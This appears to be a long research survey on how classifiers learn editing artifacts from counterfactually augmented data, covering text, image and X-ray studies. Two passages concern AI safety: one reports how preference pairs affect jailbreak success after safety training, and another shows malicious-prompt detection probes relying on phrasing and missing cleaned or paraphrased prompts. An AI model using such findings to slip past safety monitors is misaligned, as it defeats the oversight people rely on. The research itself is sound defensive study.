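The classifier might have produced this result because it learned the marks of editing, or because it saw less varied language in training. The counterfactual set contains 42,500 different four-word sequences and the ordinary set 60,200, because a minimal edit repeats most of its original. Huang and colleagues point to this difference, and their main comparison does not show that editing marks are the more likely explanation.

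The finding is also less settled than their title implies. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, report that models generally did better when trained on edited data than on the same amount of original data, on both sentiment and inference. The exception was a small recurrent network on inference.

### Features that the editors left alone

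Joshi and He attribute the disappointing results to incomplete edits. In their linear model, a label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The meaningful features are scattered around yμ and the spurious ones around yν, where μ and ν are fixed vectors. An ideal edit moves the meaningful features from yμ to −yμ and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. Each spurious feature then has the same average under both labels in the combined data, so ordinary least-squares regression gives it a weight of zero.

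Meaningful features that an incomplete edit leaves in place get a weight of zero for the same reason.

Fan and colleagues call this effect myopia and compare the resulting classifier with an ideal one that uses every meaningful feature and no spurious one. Let e, u and r be the squared sizes of the ideal weights on the edited features, the unedited meaningful features, and the spurious features. The similarity to the ideal classifier, where 1 is a perfect match, is

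1/√(1 + r/(e + u)) without edits, and 1/√(1 + u/e) with them.

If the spurious features are as strong as all the meaningful ones together, so that r = e + u, the classifier trained without edits scores 0.71. With edits it scores 0.89 if the editor covers 80% of the meaningful features, but only 0.55 if the editor covers 30%. The two classifiers score the same when the editor covers half. Joshi and He's threshold of about 0.77 came from a different measure of error.

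Joshi and He then looked for the effect in the inference data. They sorted the revisions by the kind of change, trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 revisions of one kind, and tested it on revisions of every kind. They trained the baseline model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Word swapped | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
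|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Swapped words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on swapped or inserted words did well on the same kind of revision but usually did worse than the baseline on the others. After training on insertions, accuracy on changed negations fell by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases carried over better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the other changes. The harm was less general on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where training on swapped words beat the baseline on every kind of revision.

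Incomplete edits explain the results in this table well. Editing traces could still account for part of the classifiers' success on matching revisions, because crowd workers in the same project wrote both the training and the test revisions and may have shared habits. The experiment can't separate the effect of a worker's habitual insertions from the effect of their meaning.

Joshi and He found that including more kinds of revision in a training set fixed at 1,400 examples raised accuracy on outside data, in this case MultiNLI. Adding more revisions of the same kind helped less. Counterfactual data gave better results than ordinary data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With larger sets, RoBERTa scored 70.0% after training on counterfactual data and 73.8% after training on ordinary data, while BERT scored about the same with either.

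### A habit that classifiers did learn

One result in the inference data looks like a learned editing artifact. Huang and colleagues used a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the correct label, but it contains a negation, which SNLI's writers often used to create contradictions. The model trained on originals and revisions did worse on this test than the one trained on the originals alone. A lack of varied language can't explain that, because adding the revisions roughly doubled the number of different four-word sequences.

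Joshi and He found the likely cause in the training data. Among original hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't", contradiction was already the most common label, and adding the revisions increased its share. The editors had evidently used negation when they needed a contradiction. Models trained on the counterfactual data scored 49.6% on the test with the added phrase, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary examples. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively.

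These losses of about eight points are twice RoBERTa's overall loss on MultiNLI, so they probably reflect more than a weaker model. Negation here is a direction-specific trace, so the models could learn it without recognizing edited text. They only had to associate a label with a word that the editors overused, and that association was already in the original data.

Revisions also increased the share of entailments among examples whose hypothesis takes nearly all its words from the premise. It is unclear whether this further hurt accuracy, since models trained on either kind of data got fewer than 10% of the relevant test examples right.

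### False alarms about harmless posts

In hate speech detection, the most worrying mistake is flagging harmless posts that mention a group of people. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, measured how often classifiers did this on social media posts that mention a gender or another identity, and on HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate speech detectors. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless posts flagged, first by classifiers trained without edited examples and then by those trained with them.

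| Task and test | BERT | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, social media posts | 16 → 37 | 19 → 29 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32 → 49 | 32 → 60 |
| Hate speech, social media posts | 36 → 43 | 12 → 31 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24 → 8 | 45 → 50 |

False alarms rose in seven of the eight comparisons, but the classifiers missed fewer harmful posts in all eight, and their overall scores improved.

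Sen and Samory's team attributes the false alarms to identity words. Sexist posts often mention women, and the edits may lead a classifier to rely on such words regardless of context. In support, the team found that BERT models trained only on edits to identity words made the most false alarms on HateCheck, for both tasks.

One way an editing trace could produce the same result is through deleted words. If editors make sexist posts harmless by removing "women", the word becomes evidence of sexism in the training data. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen and colleagues later confirmed that both people and ChatGPT tended to delete gender words when making these edits.

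A classifier can also use whether a post was edited as a shortcut. In the sexism data, edits only turned sexist posts into harmless ones. Half of the training posts were unedited and sexist, a quarter were unedited and harmless, and a quarter were edited and harmless. An unedited post was therefore sexist two times out of three, and a classifier that used only this shortcut would label 75% of the training set correctly. Every test post is unedited, so such a classifier would flag too many harmless posts and miss fewer sexist ones, as these classifiers did. The hate speech data had edits in both directions, which removes this shortcut, and the results were more mixed.

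The fit is suggestive, but the researchers did not test this explanation, and their own also accounts for the results. The tasks also differ in their posts, editors and the share of edits in the training data. Repeating the sexism experiment with neutral edits of sexist posts would show whether the flag matters.

### Edits that failed to change the label

Language models leave more editing traces than people do, so the 2023 comparison of human and machine edits by Sen and colleagues might seem to test the effect of those traces. They trained RoBERTa and other classifiers on originals together with edits from people, ChatGPT, or the smaller models Polyjuice and Flan-T5. On hate speech from other sources, human edits gave the best results and ChatGPT's came second. For sexism, a mix of human and machine edits worked best.

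ChatGPT changed about 12 words per sexist post, compared with 2.4 for people. In the hate speech dataset, it changed 14.5 words per hateful or harmless post, compared with 6.7 for people. But its edits were probably less useful for a simpler reason: many of them did not flip the label, though the researchers had assumed that every edit did. When two of the researchers checked 100 edits from each model for each task, 57% of the machine edits for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech had not flipped it. Polyjuice and Flan-T5, which changed only two or three words per post, failed most often, but ChatGPT also failed in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. Edits made up half of the hate speech training data, so if the sample is representative, about a fifth of the labels in ChatGPT's version were wrong.

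The study also contains an obvious editing artifact that a classifier did not learn. ChatGPT sometimes refused to make a harmless post hateful, and although the researchers filtered out most refusals, a few stayed in the training data with the label "hate". One of them recommends promoting respect and kindness in all communications. To see how well the classifier had learned each example, the researchers measured how much its text raised the predicted probability of its assigned label. The result for this refusal was −4.4 bits, which means the classifier gave "hate" a probability of about 2% if the two labels are about equally common. It classified the refusal by its content, presumably because there were too few refusals for it to learn to associate them with "hate".

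ChatGPT's hate speech edits were mostly easier for the classifier to learn than human edits. Editing artifacts could explain this, but so could blunter wording. Sen and colleagues suggest that people write more ambiguous examples, and that these help a classifier perform better on new data.

### No direct test in text

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a text classifier trained on counterfactual pairs relies on signs of editing. The studies above measure accuracy on new data, which can drop for many reasons.

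The closest evidence comes from models that match captions to pictures. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) examined versions of CLIP trained on false captions made by small edits, like those in the caption benchmarks described earlier. They tested how these models score a caption that has been reworded but is still true. The table gives the scores for a picture of brown grass, where a higher score means a better match.

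| Caption | Ordinary CLIP | Trained on false edits | Trained on false and harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (harmless) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Training on false edits made the model rank the original caption above the false one, as intended, but it also moved a harmless rewording below both. Every edited caption in that training was false, so a model could do well by giving a lower score to anything that looked edited. Kamath and colleagues call this fault oversensitivity and reduce it by adding harmless edits to the training data.

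The example fits a model that treats editing as a sign of falsehood. It also fits one that has learned to treat unusual words that way, since hardly anybody calls grass "chestnut". The two explanations are similar because edits can introduce unusual words.

### Preferred and rejected answers from different models

A similar problem arises in teaching language models which answers people prefer. In direct preference optimization, or DPO, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair the training minimizes

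−log σ(β[log π(preferred)/π₀(preferred) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]).

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The training therefore rewards any change that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. If the preferred answers all come from one source and the rejected ones from another, copying the first source's style is enough to earn that reward.

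In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of building such pairs for safety training. They trained six language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then gave each model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o judged whether a model had fully complied. The table shows the results averaged over the six models.

| Preferred and rejected answers | Does the source reveal which is preferred? | Harmful requests that succeeded |
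|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | always | 54% |
| A larger model's answer over the model's own | always | 55% |
| The answer people chose over the model's own | always | 57% |
| Best and worst from six similar models | sometimes | 28% |
| Best and worst from eleven models | sometimes | 22% |
| Best and worst of the model's own | never | 14% |

The training showed signs of a shortcut. When GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly. When both answers came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and the preferred and rejected answers overlapped. Scores on general tests hardly differed between the methods, so the problem was specific to safety.

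However, the rows also differ in how well the pairs reflect a preference for safety. In the bottom three, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. In the top three, nobody checked that the preferred answer was safer than the rejected one. If a model had already refused a harmful request, training would have made that refusal less likely. This alone could explain much of the gap between the top and bottom rows.

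Comparing only the bottom three rows avoids that problem and shrinks the advantage of using a single source to between 8 and 14 points. The advantage also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a cruder one, based on keywords in the answers, that reverses the order. By that measure, averaged over the same models, 54% of requests succeeded after training on the model's own answers and 36% after training on answers from eleven models.

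They also tried to find the trace by removing likely candidates from one of the datasets. Before these changes, 51% of harmful requests succeeded against the model they report. Matching the average length of preferred and rejected answers changed this to 49%, removing formatting marks to 60%, and keeping only pairs of equal relevance to 53%. So none of these differences was responsible on its own. Earlier experiments on recognizing language models by their prose suggest that many other signals remain after such cleaning. The study gives good evidence that a model can quickly learn to separate two sources, but weaker evidence that learning this made the models unsafe.

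### Training on the sources separately

The remedies so far have changed the data, but a team can also change how it trains. The two-stage method of Qraitem and colleagues has the best results, though it needs two rounds of training and a balanced dataset for the first round. When they left gender out of the prompts for CelebA-HQ, the generator produced an unbalanced set, and worst-group accuracy fell from 82.3% to 77.6%.

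To adapt the method, the team with the hateful comments would train first on edited comments and then on untouched ones. The edited set would need both labels, so the team would have to add neutral edits of hateful comments to its one-way rewrites. The untouched comments would still have the website's original bias, so if most hateful comments mention migrants, the classifier could relearn that association in the second stage. Separating each original from its edit also loses the direct contrast that makes counterfactual pairs attractive.

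### Treating the source as a group

A team that trains on originals and edits together can use a group-robust loss, which keeps the classifier from raising its average accuracy by doing worse on small groups. GroupDRO gives more weight to groups on which the classifier is doing badly, and resampling draws equally from every group. To deal with editing traces, the team defines the groups by label, background condition and source (original or edited), instead of by label and condition alone. The team always knows the source because it made the edits.

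Qraitem and colleagues found that such methods raised the worst-group accuracy of additive mixing from 52.6% to 69.0%, averaged over their three datasets. Two-stage training reached 70.3% without a special loss. Adding GroupDRO or resampling to the second stage raised accuracy by about three more points, probably by limiting what the network relearned from the biased photographs.

The gain for mixing doesn't measure how much harm the source had done, since these losses also correct the original bias. Including the source in the group definitions has the drawback of doubling the number of groups. When 99.9% of a class shares one background, its smallest real group contains very few photographs, and the network may memorize them if the loss gives them great weight.

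Fan and colleagues also use the source of each example, but they don't group examples by topic or background. They treat originals and edits as two environments and add an invariant risk minimization penalty, which is zero only if rescaling the classifier's outputs would not improve them in either environment. A second penalty pulls the internal representations of an original and its edit together, except in the direction that determines the label. The two penalties together raised accuracy on outside data by 1.0 to 5.9 points. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0% on sentiment with human edits, from 81.6% to 87.5% with one set of automatic edits, and from 71.0% to 72.7% on inference.

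The aim was to recover the features that incomplete edits hide, but the first penalty does not protect against the joint cue. In the running example, a classifier that combines the edited flag with the mention of migrants is right on 90% of originals and 90% of edits. If its confidence is also 90%, rescaling would not improve it in either environment, so the penalty is zero. The second penalty is more promising because it discourages the network from representing the flag, which differs between an original and its edit. Nobody has measured whether it does so in practice.

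Two other approaches need no groups, but neither has a published result on counterfactual pairs. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) proposes using a record of which parts of an image are synthetic to steer which pixels influence the prediction. A team that inpaints rackets already has this record in its masks. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) trains a generative model for each label and chooses the label under which the input is most probable. This method achieved the best results to date on five standard tests of distribution shift, because a generative model has to account for every feature, not only the easiest. A stock phrase that appeared under only one label would still count as evidence for that label.

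### Pairing the classifier with a model of the trace

A product of experts uses a second model that sees only the trace. During training, the two models' probabilities for each label are multiplied and rescaled to sum to one:

p(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_trace(label).

Training adjusts only the main classifier, and the team discards the trace model afterward. Suppose the trace model gives a tidy comment a 0.9 probability of being harmless, while the main classifier rates both labels equally likely. If the comment is harmless, the product already gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, so the main classifier has little to learn. If the comment is hateful, the correct label gets only 0.1, and the main classifier has to learn much more from the comment itself. Tidy hateful comments therefore affect it most. Purely one-way data contains none, so the trace model is always right and the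 main classifier has almost nothing to learn.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, tried a variant on the ordinary SNLI data, with a hypothesis-only classifier as the trace model. The method weights each training example by about 1/c^1.5, where c is the trace model's confidence in the label it rates most probable, instead of multiplying probabilities. This reduces the influence of every example on which the trace model is confident, including those it gets wrong. A true product would emphasize the confidently wrong examples.

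Accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the main classifier's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% of examples to 45.0%. Some agreement is expected, because two models agree whenever both are right. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in another. If the lower figure is correct, two models with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 44% of examples, so the method removed most of the agreement beyond that level. If the higher figure is correct, they would agree on about 54%, and the reported agreement would be hard to interpret.

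The method added little training time. Training took 3.0 hours instead of 3.2, plus 0.2 hours for the hypothesis-only model. But the evidence is thin. The curves comparing weighting strengths come from a simulation, not trained models, and the example weights Mathew lists differ from one another by more than the formula allows.

For edited comments, the audit's direction detector could serve as the trace model. Its input would need to include the topic, or it could not represent a joint cue. The input must exclude the hatred itself, because the main classifier would otherwise also learn not to rely on it. As with partial-input tests, this separation is harder for a single comment than for inference data.

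## Testing whether a trained classifier reads the concept

Testing the trained classifier on held-out counterfactual pairs can't reveal an editing shortcut if those pairs come from the same editor as the training pairs, because they carry the same traces. In the one-way data, a classifier that only checks whether a comment is edited labels both halves of every held-out pair correctly. In the two-way data about migrants, a classifier that uses only the joint cue labels both halves correctly in 90% of the pairs. Adding more test pairs from the same editor would only make these misleading scores more precise.

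The team has to break the link between trace and label in the test data. Four tests do this, listed here from least to most informative about the cause of a failure.

### Accuracy on untouched examples

The most relevant test for everyday use is accuracy on real comments that the team has not edited. When Sen and colleagues compared human and machine editors, they kept edited posts out of their test sets and added collections not used in training. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) also tests on such collections.

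The mix of examples matters as much as their origin. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They varied how many of the diseased patients in the training set had a pacemaker, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The last two columns show how much the classifier's confidence changed when an image generator added or removed the pacemaker.

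| Diseased training images with a pacemaker | AUROC, test set with the same bias | AUROC, balanced test set | Average size of shift | Average drop when the pacemaker is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The most biased classifier had nearly perfect accuracy on natural images that shared its bias but did little better than guessing on balanced ones. The team therefore needs enough tidy hateful comments and untidy harmless ones to measure accuracy on each group.

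A low score doesn't show why a classifier failed. Weng and colleagues point out that if pacemakers tend to appear with text markers on the X-rays, the drop in AUROC can't show which one the classifier used. The hate classifier could likewise fail because of editing traces, incomplete edits or unfamiliar slang.

### Predictions that change under a neutral edit

Next, the team can use the language model that produced the training data to make neutral edits to untouched comments, then count how many predictions change. These edits leave the comments as hateful as before, so a classifier that relies only on hatefulness should rarely change its predictions.

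Some predictions will change anyway, so the team needs a baseline. In the table above, relying on pacemakers would have helped the classifier trained on balanced data very little, yet its confidence moved by 0.12 on average. The shifts went in both directions and almost canceled out. The predictions of a classifier that treats tidy prose as harmless would shift mostly in one direction, so the team should record the direction of each change as well as the number of changes.

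An edit may also turn out not to be neutral. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes testing automatic reviewers with both neutral edits and edits meant to damage a paper's reasoning. When people checked the damaging edits, they disagreed about 40% of those made to conclusions. For example, inserting "significant" may or may not add a statistical claim. People should therefore relabel the team's edited comments without seeing the classifier's predictions.

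What a test can show also depends on who or what edited its examples. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* also uses TextAttack, a program that searches for changes that fool a classifier while keeping the label. Failing that test shows that a classifier is fragile, but it gives little evidence about whether the classifier relies on traces left by the training editor, because TextAttack chooses its changes to defeat the classifier.

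Matton and colleagues measure reliance on a known cue, such as gender, by comparing two edits of the same text instead of an edit with its original. As with Reber and colleagues' double rewrites, any trace that both edits share then cancels out. For each text x and two values of the cue, s and s′, they compute

d = logit f(x edited to s) − logit f(x edited to s′),

where f is the predicted probability of the label and logit f = log[f/(1 − f)]. They average d over the texts. If the cue and the rest of the text are independent within each label, an ideally trained classifier would shift by λ(s) − λ(s′), where

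λ(s) = log[P(s | label 1)/P(s | label 0)].

The team can use the formula to estimate how large a shift to expect. In the earlier one-way example, tidy punctuation appeared in 80% of the harmless training comments and 10% of the hateful ones. Tidying a comment should lower its predicted log-odds of being hateful by about 3.6, enough to reduce a predicted probability from 97% to 50%.

### Training editors against test editors

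If the team has pairs from several editors, it can train one classifier on each editor's pairs and test every classifier on held-out pairs from all of them. If each classifier scores high only on pairs from the editor it was trained on, this suggests that the classifiers have learned something specific to each editor.

Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, ran a comparison of this kind on models that search for restatements of a mathematics problem. The benchmark they examined, MathNet-Retrieve, uses the language model Gemini 3 Flash to write the restatements. Habibullah and colleagues trained copies of one small model on 6,145 examples each:

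- One copy used pairs that another language model, Qwen3-32B, had written with the benchmark's own prompt.
- Another used pairs that a computer algebra system had generated and verified.
- A third combined restatements that a language model had written from an unrelated prompt with the computer algebra system's near-misses, which are problems that look similar but differ mathematically.

The table shows how often each model ranked the correct restatement first, in percent. Here the columns are the training editors.

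| Test and its source | No extra training | Computer algebra | Unrelated prompt | Benchmark's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark questions, language model | 8.3 | 17.1 | 46.9 | 62.4 |
| Same problem printed in two languages, people | 84.7 | 56.5 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| Same problem reprinted in one language, people | 62.4 | 51.3 | 39.2 | 46.3 |

The model trained with the benchmark's prompt beat the one trained on computer algebra by 45.3 points on the benchmark and by 9.7 points on problems printed in two languages. The difference between these leads, which allows for one test being easier than the other, is 35.6 points (95% confidence interval 29.5 to 41.5). The extra training also made all three models worse than the original at finding real duplicates.

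Because all the training was in English, some of the loss on the bilingual test may come from weaker performance in other languages. The single-language test avoids this problem, but it has only 125 questions, so the difference it shows between the same two models could be due to chance.

The prompt unrelated to the benchmark recovered about 30 of the 45 points, while translating the problems into another language and back, without a language model, recovered fewer than two. A classifier trained on one language model's edits may therefore do well on another's because both models leave similar artifacts. Edits made by people or fixed rules are a stricter test, and the table should always include unedited examples.

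The model a classifier is built on may also matter. Sen and colleagues found that classifiers built on Flan-T5 gained more than RoBERTa did from edits by Flan-T5 and Polyjuice. This could be because the Flan-T5 classifiers share patterns with the models that generated the edits, or because Flan-T5 and RoBERTa differ in other ways.

Incomplete edits can produce the same pattern as traces. If one editor replaces slurs and another removes threats, a classifier trained on one editor's pairs will do best on that editor's pairs, even if neither editor leaves traces. This may be why Joshi and He's classifiers did best on the kind of revision they had trained on.

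### Two generators in a chest X-ray study

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used one generator to make training images and another to test the resulting classifiers. The classifiers had to detect effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs. The shortcut was the direction of the X-ray. Patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from back to front (PA), and those who can't, from front to back (AP).

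The researchers first checked whether editing the view could reveal the shortcut. They built ten training sets in which the view predicted effusion increasingly strongly. In the weakest set, 10% of AP images and 18% of PA images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% and 81% in the strongest. They trained a classifier on each set, used a generator to switch the view of every test image, and counted how many predictions changed.

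The change rate rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it was a much weaker sign of bias. The researchers also ran a control without a generator, in which they mirrored the images, shifted them slightly and varied their color. The change rate under this control stayed flat across levels of bias, so biased classifiers were not simply more sensitive to every disturbance.

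The control doesn't rule out an effect of artifacts left by the generator, since the control images never passed through it. A better control would have the generator redraw each image without changing the view. The edits may also have altered the signs of disease. In the study's main comparison of generators, a separate effusion classifier agreed with the original label on only 73% of images after a change of view, though that classifier also makes mistakes. These problems may explain some of the 11%, but they are less likely to explain the steady rise with bias.

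The researchers then tried to remove the shortcut by adding view-switched images to the training data. This could create a joint cue, because PA suggests effusion in the biased originals and AP suggests it in the edited images. A classifier that recognizes edited images can apply one rule to them and the other to the originals. If the researchers then use the same generator to switch a PA image to AP, the classifier still predicts effusion, so it passes the test while relying on the view.

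To avoid this circularity, Xing and colleagues used separate generators for the training images and the test. The generator for the training images kept an autoencoder trained on X-rays from another hospital, and it visibly distorted the area around the lungs even when no change was requested. The generator for the test had an autoencoder adapted to the new images, which halved the reconstruction error. The table shows the results at the highest level of bias.

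| Training data | Predictions that changed with the view | AUROC, real images | AUROC, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data only | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Extra copies of rare combinations | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.581 |
| Cropping, rotation and similar changes | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.528 |
| Images with the view switched | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.683 |

Adding the edited images greatly reduced the change rate but hardly affected the AUROC on real images. The AUROC gap between the two real views fell only from 0.084 to 0.071, whereas adding extra copies of rare combinations reduced it to 0.030. These estimates vary considerably between training runs. Both generators started from the same pretrained model, so they may share traces that the classifier learned to recognize. Testing on real X-rays with view and disease balanced would help show whether the classifier had stopped using the view or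 had learned the joint cue.

### Crossing the concept with editing

A two-by-two test measures the effects of the concept and of editing separately. Suppose the team collects 800 unedited comments, 400 hateful and 400 harmless, and makes a copy of each with a neutral edit. The invented counts below show how many comments in each group the classifier flags as hateful.

| | Untouched | Edited |
|---|---|---|
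| Hateful | 360 of 400 (90%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Harmless | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |

The effect of the concept is the average difference between the rows. Hateful comments are flagged 70 points more often than harmless ones when untouched and 55 points more often when edited, an average of 62.5 points. The effect of editing is the average difference between the columns. Editing lowers the flag rate by 30 points for hateful comments and 15 points for harmless ones, so its average effect is −22.5 points. The interaction is how much the effect of the concept changes after editing, which is 55 − 70 = −15 points.

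If the four cells are independent, the standard error of the interaction is

√[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.95)/400] = 0.037.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points, so the 95% interval for the interaction is −22 to −8 points. The standard error of each average effect is half as large, which gives intervals of 59 to 66 points for the concept and −26 to −19 points for editing. These intervals assume that the cells are independent, but each edited comment comes from an untouched one. The team should instead resample the 800 original comments many times, keeping each with its edit, and recompute the effects. If the classifier tends to treat a comment and its edit alike, this will narrow the intervals for editing and the interaction but widen the one for the concept.

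The classifier detects hatred, but it also uses editing as evidence that a comment is harmless. Only 20% of the unedited harmless comments were flagged, so editing could not have lowered that rate by 30 percentage points. Log-odds have no lower limit, so they are a better scale for measuring the interaction. Editing lowers the log-odds score by 1.79 for hateful comments and 1.56 for harmless ones. The interaction, which is the difference between these effects, is −0.23, with an interval from −0.87 to 0.41. The data are therefore consistent with a classifier that subtracts about the same amount from the log-odds score of any edited comment.

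The next table shows the results the test would give for a classifier that relied entirely on one cue. Each pair of figures gives the percentages of hateful and harmless comments flagged, and the effects are in percentage points.

| What the classifier uses | Untouched | Edited | Concept | Editing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited flag, from one-way data | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
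| Joint cue, topics as in the original data | 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 | 0 | 0 | −160 |
| Joint cue, topics balanced | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "It's important that", in 80% of rewrites toward "harmless" | 100 / 100 | 100 / 20 | 40 | −40 | 80 |

The joint cue produces a large interaction if 90% of the hateful comments and 10% of the harmless ones mention migrants. If the team balances the topics, the errors cancel and all three effects vanish. Calculating the effects separately for each topic reveals the cue again, because editing lowers the share flagged by 100 percentage points among comments that mention migrants and raises it by 100 among the others.

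For the stock phrase in the last row, the edited comments must be flips, because neutral edits may not contain the phrase. A classifier that uses the phrase then separates the labels better in edited comments than in untouched ones. A classifier that detects hatred itself could show the same pattern if the editor writes unusually blunt comments. To distinguish the two, the team can insert the phrase into hateful comments and see whether the classifier stops flagging them.

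A classifier trained on incomplete edits may miss insinuations, and one trained on off-target changes may flag criticism of immigration policy. Either error can occur equally often in both columns, so these flaws don't necessarily produce an effect of editing.

The test also assumes a clear line between edited and untouched text. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, uses a related design that varies who wrote a text and whether a language model rewrote it. *ARB* notes as a limitation that people may revise a model's output, use several models or mix their own passages with generated ones. A website will also have comments written in these ways, and the effect of editing on them may lie anywhere between the two columns.

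### Malicious form without malicious content

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated content from form in much the same way. They studied probes that other researchers had proposed for detecting malicious prompts. These probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. They learned to distinguish prompts in collections of malicious requests from ordinary instructions and correctly labeled at least 98% of similar test prompts.

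The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the malicious prompts with harmless ones that looked or sounded similar, while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected malicious content should have labeled these prompts benign. Across three language models, four collections of malicious prompts and two of benign ones, the probes labeled only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts benign.

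GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts to remove the typical phrasing of the malicious collections. The table gives the percentage of prompts from one collection, AdvBench, that the probes labeled correctly. The correct label is "malicious" for the originals and "benign" for the cleaned and paraphrased versions.

| Language model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
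| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the malicious collections. The cleaned and paraphrased prompts were all harmless, and GPT-4o had edited both sets, so neither content nor editing alone explains the difference between them.

Other results support this. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original task, so the collections were easy to tell apart by wording. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Yet when the researchers asked the language models directly whether the original prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96% of the time, so the information was available to them but the probes had learned something easier.

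The comparison covers three of the four combinations of content and form in a two-by-two design. It omits malicious content in an ordinary form, which the researchers could have produced by paraphrasing the original malicious prompts. The closest evidence comes from testing probes on malicious collections left out of their training data. The probes caught between 0% and 31% of the prompts in one collection and at most 43% in another, but the collections differed in topic as well as form.

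The cleaned prompts may also have been hard to classify because replacing words by sound can produce nonsense, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", which a paraphrase may repair. The results also depend on GPT-4o having removed the harm from the prompts. The study covers only English prompts and one type of language model.

The probes' shortcut came from combining unrelated collections, not from an editor. Adding the cleaned prompts to the training data could remove this shortcut, since each forms a counterfactual pair with its original. But all the cleaned prompts would be benign and edited by GPT-4o, so the probes could instead learn to associate signs of GPT-4o's editing with benign prompts.

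### Judging edits by what they teach

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) propose judging an image editor by whether its edits improve a classifier. They start with a classifier that has learned a known shortcut, such as using a person's sex to predict blond hair. The editor changes images until the classifier's decision flips. A "teacher", either a person or another classifier, discards edits that changed the hair. Edits that changed only a misleading feature go into the training data with the original label.

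After further training, the researchers measure accuracy on real images that they held back. They average it equally over every combination of label and misleading feature. If this average rises from A₁ to A₂, then

gain = 100 × (A₂ − A₁)/(1 − A₁).

The gain is the percentage of the remaining error that training removes. For instance, if the hate classifier's average group accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%.

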